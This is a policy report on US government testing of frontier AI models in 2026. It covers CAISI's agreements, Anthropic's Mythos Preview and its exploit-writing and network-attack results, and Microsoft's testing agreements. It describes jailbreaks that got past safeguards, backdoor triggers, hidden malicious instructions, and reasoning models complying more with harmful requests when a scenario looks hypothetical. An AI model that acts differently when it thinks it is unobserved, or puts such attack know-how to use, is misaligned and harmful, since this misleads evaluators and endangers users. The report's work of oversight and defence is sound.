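CAISI took on another kind of testing in March 2026, when it signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for the federal government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI would help evaluate models for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. GSA expected CAISI to supply testing tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks. The two agencies would also write guidelines and checklists for the rest of the government.

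NIST also used the term "pre-deployment assessments" here, but it meant tests before an agency starts using a model, which may already have been on public sale for months. The government has more leverage as a buyer, because an agency that dislikes the results can refuse to buy the product.

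## April 2026: Anthropic's Mythos and the alarm over AI hacking

On 7 April 2026, four weeks before CAISI announced its new agreements, Anthropic introduced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and kept it off general sale because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attributed the skill to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Any company that makes its models better at coding could therefore also make them better at hacking without intending to.

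### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, was good at finding vulnerabilities but hardly ever managed to write an exploit. To compare it with Mythos, Anthropic's researchers had both models try to exploit vulnerabilities that Opus had found in the Firefox browser, all since fixed. In another test, they ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects, from roughly 7,000 starting points, and graded the worst crash each model could cause. The top grade meant taking complete control of a program.

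The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
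| Anthropic: open-source programs fully hijacked | 0 | 10 |
| UK: average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| UK: full attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the institute's 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about a third of the apprentice-level tasks.

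Real attacks are harder than these tests. Anthropic's Firefox target lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so the 181 exploits would not necessarily have let an attacker take over someone's machine. (Mythos did get past such barriers on another occasion, by combining four flaws in a browser.) The British network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

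Mythos also failed a second British simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary IT part. Its scores were still rising when it reached the computing limit, so more computing power would probably have raised them further. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

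Anthropic also used Mythos to look for flaws that nobody knew about. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to experiment. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check the reports.

The oldest flaw Mythos found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer, it keeps a list of gaps, meaning data the other computer has not confirmed receiving. It checked that the end of each confirmed range was plausible, but did not check the start. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic wrapped around, and OpenBSD would treat the number as both lower and higher than it should be. It would then delete the only entry on its list, try to attach a new entry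 to the deleted one, and crash. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly.

The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Mythos also helped people with little security expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This is better evidence than a test score that the model helps non-experts, though engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

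Anthropic's broadest claim was that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most of that total depended on the model's own ratings. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic picked the most severe reports for human review, so the other ratings may be less reliable. Outsiders could check very little, because over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so it could later prove that it had them in April.

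### Project Glasswing

One of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model was its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). Anthropic expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. It compared them to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers when they first appeared but are now a standard defensive tool.

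The danger in the meantime was that a model can write an attack faster than most organisations install updates. Mythos used public information about known flaws to build one attack that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. Building it took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners would use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

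Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to sell models of that class eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to test these safeguards on a less capable Opus model. It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model that customers could not buy, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By October Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to newer models, and Glasswing members were moving to that scheme.

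Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, and a company does benefit from calling its product too powerful to sell. But *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that even David Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic who had been the White House's AI and crypto czar, thought the hacking threat was "more on the real side". The British institute's results are better evidence because it had nothing to sell.

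Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, told a conference that Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and Chinese developers to publish the weights of such models a year to a year and a half after that. If he was right, restricting one model would give defenders only a little more time.

### A blacklisted company with a model the government wanted

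Less than six weeks before the announcement, the Trump administration had tried to cut Anthropic out of government altogether. The company had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, but the two sides fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it had asked for only two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

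On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both gave their orders in social media posts that cited no legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026). The formal letters, dated 3 March, made Anthropic the first American company given that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

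The designation was narrower than the president's order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, so a defence contractor could still use Claude for other work.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A judge in San Francisco blocked Trump's government-wide order later that month, but the dispute over the Pentagon's action continued because that action rested on two legal designations. The San Francisco court found one unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

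Mythos made this position hard to maintain. By 23 April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using the model, and other agencies were testing it. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Amodei that month to discuss the model and other matters. Trump told CNBC that officials had held "very good talks" with the company.

In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, said that when one agency makes policy for the whole government through its own contract talks, other agencies that dislike the result look for exceptions.

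The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, on the grounds that Anthropic lacked the computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that the talks were collaborative. No law let officials decide who could use Mythos, but Anthropic had good reason to listen to them, because it was fighting one department in court while trying to win over several others. Relations broke down again in June, when clashes with the administration took Anthropic's models offline, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported.

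### Burns out, Fall in

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as the new director of CAISI. He held the job for four days, and the department then named Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The department told Mitchell (2026) only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's article, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

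The Post's explanation is plausible, given the dispute with the Pentagon. There were also some grounds for worrying about conflicts of interest, since Burns would have overseen tests of a recent employer's models, and Elizabeth Kelly, the office's first director, had joined Anthropic after leaving. But few people outside the leading AI companies have hands-on experience with frontier models, so ruling out their former staff would make it harder for CAISI to find experts. Fall's experience was instead in managing large scientific programmes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July after three months in the job.

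### From late April to 6 May

Fall took over just as the White House was reconsidering its hands-off approach to AI. The main events of the next two weeks were:

- 27 April to 1 May: The Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings on the security risks of advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and the other with trade groups. White House officials also told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of their plans. Axios reported that the White House was working on guidance to let agencies get round the Anthropic designation. The Pentagon, meanwhile, announced deals with seven other AI companies to use their products on classified networks.
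- 30 April: Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic".
- 4 May: The New York Times reported that Trump was considering an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives, which would look at ways to oversee new models. One option was a formal government review. The White House called talk of possible orders "speculation", according to Arab News' *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026).
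- 4 to 5 May: Axios reported a separate plan to have the Pentagon test the safety of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them.
- 5 May: CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 6 May: Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which models would be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

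The plans differed in how much power they would give the government. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to be able to block them. Hassett's comparison implied much more power, because a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the order would make testing mandatory. Hassett thought any tests would "really quite likely" extend to every AI company, and expected the order to apply to Mythos first.

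Nobody knew how to prove a model safe, and CAISI was far too small to vet models the way a drug regulator vets drugs. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) cited a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, which said the office had about 30 staff and had received $30 million in total since 2024. The think tank called CAISI "chronically underfunded" and wanted Congress to give it $50 million to $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed up to $155 million a year, plus at least as much again to set up secure computing and other facilities.

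The voluntary testing order that Trump signed in June was closer to the first-access idea than to Hassett's. Tech Policy Press objected that early access is not a safety review, because if the NSA studies a model in secret before the company sells it, the public does not learn what the NSA found out about the model's capabilities.

### Whether Mythos caused the May agreements

The timing suggests that alarm over Mythos helped bring about the agreements. CAISI announced them four weeks after Anthropic unveiled the model and one day after the Times report on vetting. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked them to officials' growing alarm about Mythos, and Claims Journal reported that the model had led the administration to speed up AI policy work it had already begun. The companies also had a new reason to sign. Axios reported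 that the leading labs saw cooperation as a way to avoid harsher measures.

The choice of companies also fits this explanation. Anthropic already had an agreement, so the new ones gave CAISI no extra access to Mythos. But if Clark was right that competitors would soon catch up, the government needed access to their models too. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Axios considered a match for Mythos by early May, was already in the programme, and the new agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

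On the other hand, CAISI had been testing models before release since 2024, and the White House had promised in its July 2025 Action Plan to evaluate frontier models together with their developers. Insurance Journal described the May agreements as fulfilling that promise. NIST did not mention Mythos in its announcement and presented the agreements as an extension of the earlier partnerships. It said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and CAISI can hardly have done most of them in the four weeks after 7 April.

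Two other arguments against Mythos as the cause are weaker. CAISI had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the date is unknown and may have been after Mythos appeared. One of Axios' sources said a testing plan was being developed before Mythos, but that was the Pentagon's plan for models used by governments. It shows that some officials already wanted more testing, but it isn't evidence that CAISI was negotiating with anyone.

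Neither CAISI nor the three companies have said when their talks began, which would be the best evidence of whether Mythos prompted the agreements. Four weeks would be quick for three large companies to agree terms for sharing unreleased models and testing them in classified settings, so the talks had probably started before Mythos. The alarm over the model probably helped to finish them. Commerce may also have wanted to show that it already had a testing programme while the White House was considering giving similar work to the Pentagon.

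## 5 May 2026: what the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI say

Neither CAISI nor the companies have published the agreements. Almost everything the public knows about the terms comes from an announcement of about 300 words, which NIST later took offline. NIST wrote that the agreements "enable" some things and "support" others, which shows fairly clearly what CAISI may do but much less clearly what the companies must do.

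The programme's stated purpose had narrowed since 2024. NIST announced the first agreements as covering "AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation" and the new ones as covering "Frontier AI National Security Testing". In May it didn't use the word "safety" or mention the British institute, CAISI's partner in the 2024 and 2025 tests.

### Before and after release

The most important term is that the government can evaluate models "before they are publicly available". NIST didn't explain which models this covers or how finished they have to be. A developer may make many versions of a model in the last weeks before release. If CAISI tests an early version, it may run into bugs like those that slowed the o1 tests, and its results may not apply to the released model. If it tests the final version, the developer may have little time to fix any problems CAISI finds.

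"Publicly available" is also vague. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 50 organisations without putting it on general sale. Under the new agreements, a company could presumably do the same before CAISI had seen the model. Companies also use new models internally, sometimes for a long time, and some of the risk starts then because someone could already steal the weights.

The agreements also cover assessment after release. CAISI can test a public product with an ordinary account, but the agreements add the company's help, including documents, copies of the model without safeguards, and engineers who answer questions. Similar help let CAISI understand ChatGPT Agent well enough to find two flaws in it. Companies keep changing their models after release, so a good result in May might no longer hold in July, and it isn't clear whether CAISI gets to test the changed versions.

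NIST also promised "targeted research" on measuring AI capabilities and improving security. CAISI's attacks on Anthropic's jailbreak filters in 2025 would fit that description. It is unclear who will choose the research subjects and whether anyone will publish the results. Google DeepMind gave more detail when it expanded its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025. Its outline of the work included sharing models, data and ideas, and writing joint reports for other researchers (Google DeepMind, 2025). NIST did not mention joint reports in May.

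### Sharing and using the findings

The agreements support "information-sharing", which presumably means that CAISI tells a company what it found and the company tells CAISI about its model. Biden's order required companies to hand over the results of their own red-team tests, but NIST listed nothing that Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI has to hand over under the new agreements.

NIST said the government wants the information partly to gain a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". A test can therefore be used to gather intelligence as well as to check a product, as the White House had argued in its Action Plan.

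NIST didn't mention any limits on how the rest of the government can use the test results. A purchasing department might want to know which model is easiest to jailbreak, and so might an agency investigating a company for misleading its customers. If CAISI can share its findings with them, companies have a reason to show CAISI less.

The other stated aim is "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix what CAISI finds. That worked when OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a business day. It's less clear what happens when the company and CAISI disagree. A filter that blocks a larger share of dangerous chemistry questions will usually block more harmless ones too, so a company can have a legitimate reason to reject a suggestion. The announcement doesn't cover whether the company has to explain a refusal, or whether CAISI can retest the repaired model.

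### Unguarded copies, other agencies and classified tests

NIST's remark that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards describes what they do in practice. It doesn't commit the three new companies to anything. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly announced agreements before that day, so the practice was probably mostly theirs. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, has a more cautious version, in which developers "may" provide such models. (The same entry classifies the agreements as a "testing requirement", which is misleading for a voluntary scheme.)

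NIST also didn't say how often developers remove all the safeguards and how often they only switch off the external filters.

Evaluators from across the government "may participate" in the tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. An NSA hacker or a nuclear weapons scientist could therefore work on a model directly instead of relying on CAISI's summary of it. A company might not welcome every agency, though. For example, Anthropic was in court at the time with the Pentagon, which has seats on the taskforce. Outsiders don't know whether a company can exclude a particular agency.

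The agreements also support testing "in classified environments". Testers can't send a secret question to a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on a system cleared for classified information. If a test finds a problem whose details are secret, CAISI may be able to tell the company only that its model can provide too much information about a certain weapon, and engineers will struggle to fix the problem without those details. Company staff with security clearances could be told more, but NIST gave no details of how this would work.

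NIST wrote that the agreements have the "flexibility" to keep up with advances in AI. This is sensible, because testers would have learned very little about Mythos from the apprentice-level hacking tasks of 2024. The parties would soon have had to renegotiate an agreement that named particular tests. But an agreement can also be flexible because the companies made few firm promises, and outsiders can't tell which kind of flexibility these agreements have.

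### What the public does not know

Without the text, outsiders can't answer some basic questions:

- How long before release does access begin? Two days would be enough to run some automated tests. Building new ones, or finding out how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, could take weeks or months. The president's June order has a figure of up to 30 days before a company gives a model to trusted partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, but that order set up a separate channel.
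- Do testers get the weights or an interface? Through an interface, testers send questions to the company's servers and read the answers, and the company can see what they are doing. With the weights, they could run the model privately, train away its refusals and study its inner workings. Classified testing doesn't settle the matter, because a company can install a model on a secure system without handing over the weights.
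- Who owns the results? A company might have the right to read a report before publication, to remove trade secrets from it, or to stop it altogether.
- How can a company withdraw? If it can leave at any time, it could do so on the day CAISI finds something serious. It's also unclear what CAISI would then have to do with its copies of the model and its test records.

NIST announced the agreements on 5 May and may have signed them earlier, though Digital Policy Alert gives 5 May as the date of signing.

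Nobody appears to have obtained the text under the Freedom of Information Act either. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, made the closest attempt when it sent requests to four government offices on 7 August. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the framework for pre-release reviews under the June order, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. It didn't ask for the CAISI agreements, and none of the requests went to NIST. The Commerce Department request went to the department's export-control bureau.

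None of the four offices had produced any records by 1 September, when the group went to court, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for records. The White House science office couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste it into an email. The Treasury and the export-control bureau had not acknowledged the requests.

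So Protect Democracy could win its case without the public learning anything about the May agreements. Someone would probably have to ask NIST for them directly. The law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and classified information, but it's hard to see how a notice period or a withdrawal clause would count as either.

### More than 40 evaluations

NIST wrote that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some on advanced models "that remain unreleased". Given the sentence before it, "such evaluations" covers tests before release, assessments after release and possibly other research. NIST didn't say how many of these evaluations belonged to each group, so the figure can't be taken as the number of models tested before release.

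It also isn't clear what counts as one evaluation. In 2024 the American institute tested o1 in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. CAISI may have tested about 40 models if that counts as one evaluation, or as few as 14 if it counts as three. The starting date is uncertain too, but if CAISI counted from the first agreements in August 2024, it completed about two evaluations a month.

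The figure counts finished tests, and few of the results are public. Detailed reports on American models are rare, and the best known are still the two from 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. MeriTalk repeated the figure correctly, but OODA Loop's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI will allow the US government to review* changed it to "40 reviews", which a reader could take to mean 40 published reviews or 40 decisions by a regulator.

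The total probably does not include CAISI's reports on Chinese models. NIST gave that number while describing what the agreements make possible, and CAISI did not need an agreement to download DeepSeek's weights.

The reference to unreleased models means that some developers had given CAISI access to models that the public couldn't use, and perhaps never would. NIST didn't name these models. Mythos Preview would fit the description if a model with limited access counts as unreleased. Others may have been ordinary products that were about to launch.

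### Which companies take part

Five companies now had agreements to give the government early access. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* called them "all five major frontier labs", which leaves out Meta. Seven weeks later, several outlets cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. That is also too strong, unless Amazon and Nvidia, which both build large models of their own, don't count as major developers.

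| Company | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Since August 2024, later renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Announced on 5 May 2026 |
| Meta | Under negotiation in June 2026 |
| Amazon, Nvidia | None announced |

The gaps matter because Meta and Nvidia have both published the weights of many of their models, and nobody can recall published weights. A government has the most to gain from testing a model before release when the model is open-weight.

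The Times reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department. Meta was friendlier in public, saying "We hope to sign the agreement soon", which Hale (2026) used as a headline. NIST doesn't appear to have announced a signing since then.

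Reports differ on what Meta was going to sign. Stanciuc presented the reviews as part of the June executive order, while Kuo wrote that Meta had yet to reach an agreement with CAISI. Kuo's version seems more likely because Meta was negotiating with the Commerce Department. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that Trump and leading AI executives agreed on a voluntary "accord" on standards in late September. This separate arrangement added no companies to CAISI's list.

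Microsoft issued a statement about its agreement and announced a parallel one with the UK AI Security Institute. The other two companies said little. Tom Lue, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, confirmed his company's agreement in a LinkedIn post, and xAI did not respond to Burg's request for comment (*Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*, 2026).

At first, NIST's statement was the only public evidence that xAI was taking part. Somewhat better evidence came in June, when Herald Business, also drawing on the Times report, wrote that all five companies had already submitted their latest models to CAISI. If that is right, the new agreements led to actual testing within about seven weeks. However, the Times relied on anonymous sources, and a company can submit a model without giving testers much time or a version without safeguards.

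### Whether voluntary testing is enough

The main objection to the agreements is that CAISI could find a serious danger and still be unable to stop the release. For example, its testers might tell a company that its model can guide a novice through making a toxin. The company could decide that its filters are good enough, expect a competitor to release a similar model the following week, and release the model anyway. Something milder probably happened in 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though government testers had got past its safeguards.

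A voluntary scheme also works least well for the companies that most need testing, because a careless developer can decline to join, or may be able to leave after joining.

People may also assume that a model is safe because the government tested it, when all they know is that a test took place. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The paper is about AI more broadly, but its argument applies to secret tests under secret agreements.

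Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany describes as CAISI's founding director, wanted the government to set up public, standardised testing tools. He thought the value of trusted, independent standards outweighed any risk from disclosing them. Public tools would help outsiders check the government's work, though some questions would have to stay private.

Defenders of the agreements can argue that early knowledge is valuable even when the government can't block anything. If CAISI learns in March that a model due in April is very good at breaking into a certain kind of system, agencies can patch their own systems and warn hospitals and power companies before its release. This argument is good for hacking but weaker for biology, because no patch protects people from a new pathogen, and better vaccines or stricter checks on DNA orders take much longer than a month. In both cases, the value of early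 knowledge depends on how much notice CAISI gets, which is one of the agreements' unpublished terms.

Defenders can also point out that companies have good reasons to cooperate. The government is a large customer. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April, eight days before CAISI's announcement, to allow classified military use of its AI. xAI sells its Grok models to federal agencies under a deal that the purchasing agency, GSA, described as its cheapest and longest of the kind so far, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. A company in this position would be foolish to ignore a warning from CAISI, especially since the warning could come up in court if someone were later hurt.

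These incentives are weaker for a company that sells little to the government, because it has less to lose by refusing. They also give officials informal power that they could misuse. Stanciuc called the reviews voluntary "at least in name", and a company that depends on the administration's goodwill may find it hard to refuse other requests. Protect Democracy worried that political donations or financial ties could affect which companies officials favour. It offered no evidence that this had happened in CAISI's testing, but nobody can rule it out while the criteria are secret.

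The last reply is that a voluntary scheme is the best CAISI can do for now, because only Congress could make testing compulsory. This is right about CAISI, which has no statutory powers, but less convincing about the government as a whole. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models worldwide within 90 minutes. It lifted the controls on 30 June. El-Mallawany called this use of export controls unprecedented.

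The executive branch was able to stop a model without a new law, at least for a few weeks, but it had no public standard for deciding which models are too dangerous. In El-Mallawany's account, legal experts argued that any such power needs meaningful standards and a defined process, and Anthropic's chief executive had asked for safeguards against political favouritism. The lack of a standard seems to me the better argument for going to Congress. A statute could specify what a model has to do before the government can hold it back, who decides, and how the company can appeal.

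A contract could achieve some of this sooner. Federal laboratories such as NIST can sign binding research agreements with companies, and a company could promise CAISI 30 days with every new model, or a written answer to every serious finding. That would give CAISI time to warn the rest of the government, though it wouldn't stop a company determined to release a dangerous model. The May agreements may already contain promises like these.

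## Microsoft's parallel agreement with the UK AI Security Institute

Microsoft has described its agreements in more detail than Google DeepMind or xAI have, and it has a binding research agreement with NIST. Its first account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, came out on 5 May, the day of CAISI's announcement. In it, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described two new agreements, one with CAISI and one with the UK AI Security Institute. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that all three companies had agreed to testing by both bodies, but only Microsoft announced a British agreement that day. Microsoft added some details later in the year in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

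### What the two agreements cover

Both agreements provide for joint work to test Microsoft's frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. Crampton said governments were involved because they have national security expertise that a company lacks. The research differs between the two countries.

| | With the US | With the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Memorandum of understanding with CAISI; research agreement with NIST | Collaboration agreement |
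| Research announced in May | Better methods for adversarial testing, with shared datasets and workflows | Methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards; how conversational AI affects people in sensitive contexts |
| Details added later | Hidden malicious instructions, jailbreaks, and whether systems follow safety instructions | Cybersecurity and reliability of AI agents |

In adversarial testing, testers act like attackers or try to provoke unexpected failures. Crampton compared it to stress-testing a car's airbags and brakes. Microsoft, NIST and CAISI want to make such tests more systematic and easier to repeat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores shifted between the two rounds of testing in 2024, partly because the institutes had changed their methods. Shared datasets and workflows would make it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

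The model's behaviour can also change with the test. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt made the situation look hypothetical or free of consequences. Obviously artificial test questions could therefore fail to show what the model would do for a real user.

A company that helps develop the tests for its own models could train on the questions, even by accident. Neither side has said whether CAISI will keep a separate set of questions to itself.

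The American research also builds on Microsoft's work on backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, that someone planted during training. Microsoft's researchers found that a fragment of the trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor, and they built a scanner that looks for likely triggers. This work would be useful to CAISI, whose duties include looking for backdoors in foreign models.

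The British agreement is broader in that it covers research on "sensitive contexts", which include conversations about health, personal problems and emotional distress. People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products. Research on such conversations would be hard to fit into CAISI's mandate, which concentrates on "demonstrable risks" to national security. For example, a chatbot that encourages lonely people to depend on it could do harm on a large scale without being a weapon.

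It isn't clear how much of this research the British institute is doing. Microsoft mentioned only the work on agents under the British agreement in its transparency report, and listed research on emotional dependency under a separate memorandum with Australia. The British project may still be under way, since Microsoft wrote that the agreement "includes" the agent research.

### Microsoft's models and OpenAI's

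Crampton wrote about "Microsoft's frontier models", which most likely means the models Microsoft builds itself under the name MAI. Microsoft is better known for selling other companies' models, such as OpenAI's, which it offers through its Azure cloud service and uses in its Copilot assistant. OpenAI has its own agreements with both governments, so the institutes didn't need Microsoft's permission to test OpenAI's models.

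Microsoft did not name the models it would submit. The likeliest candidates are its large general-purpose ones:

- **MAI-Thinking-1** is a reasoning model that went to selected customers first and became publicly available in preview form on 12 August. In Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), the company reported that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a difficult coding benchmark and that human raters preferred it to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, the company's own tests showed it to be strongest in mathematics and behind other models elsewhere.
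- **MAI-Base-2** is a much larger model whose initial training Microsoft had finished by October. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI business, told staff that it beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Business Insider. A base model still needs further training before it is a useful product.
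- **MAI Code 2** came out on 17 November. In Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), the company put it at 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at a much lower price.

Even in these comparisons, which are all Microsoft's own, its released general models are a little behind the best ones. MAI-Thinking-1 matched Opus 4.6 at coding, but Opus 4.6 was far behind Mythos at writing exploits. So in May the governments probably had less to fear from Microsoft's models than from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The agreements could become more important if MAI-Base-2 is as good as Suleyman told his staff.

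Microsoft's models are harder to separate from OpenAI's in products that use both. In July Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model for finding and fixing software flaws, for use inside a larger system called MDASH. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scored zero on a benchmark for writing exploits and about 31% on another for attacking flaws in web applications. But MDASH passes the hardest cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, and the combination scored about 96%, 12 points more than Mythos, on CyberGym, a benchmark for analysing flaws in real software.

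Testing only Microsoft's model would reveal some ability to attack web applications but could easily underestimate the whole system, and testing only GPT-5.4 would not show how well the two models work together. Somebody needs to test the whole system, and the May statement doesn't make clear that either agreement covers this. In its transparency report, Microsoft wrote more broadly that outside evaluators can examine its "AI models and systems", which seems to include MDASH and Copilot. That broader reading would be more useful, since a test of the model's answers alone would probably have missed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

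### How firm the commitment is

Microsoft promised to collaborate, apply what it learns to its products, and share its lessons. It didn't commit to submitting a set number of models, giving a set period of notice, or delaying releases until results are in. Microsoft didn't mention testing before release; that detail comes from NIST's announcement. As far as outsiders can tell, the agreement would allow Microsoft to release a model the day after giving it to CAISI.

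The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* added nothing firmer. Its three short paragraphs repeated the research subjects, called for "sustained two-way collaboration" between governments and companies, and referred readers to Microsoft for the rest.

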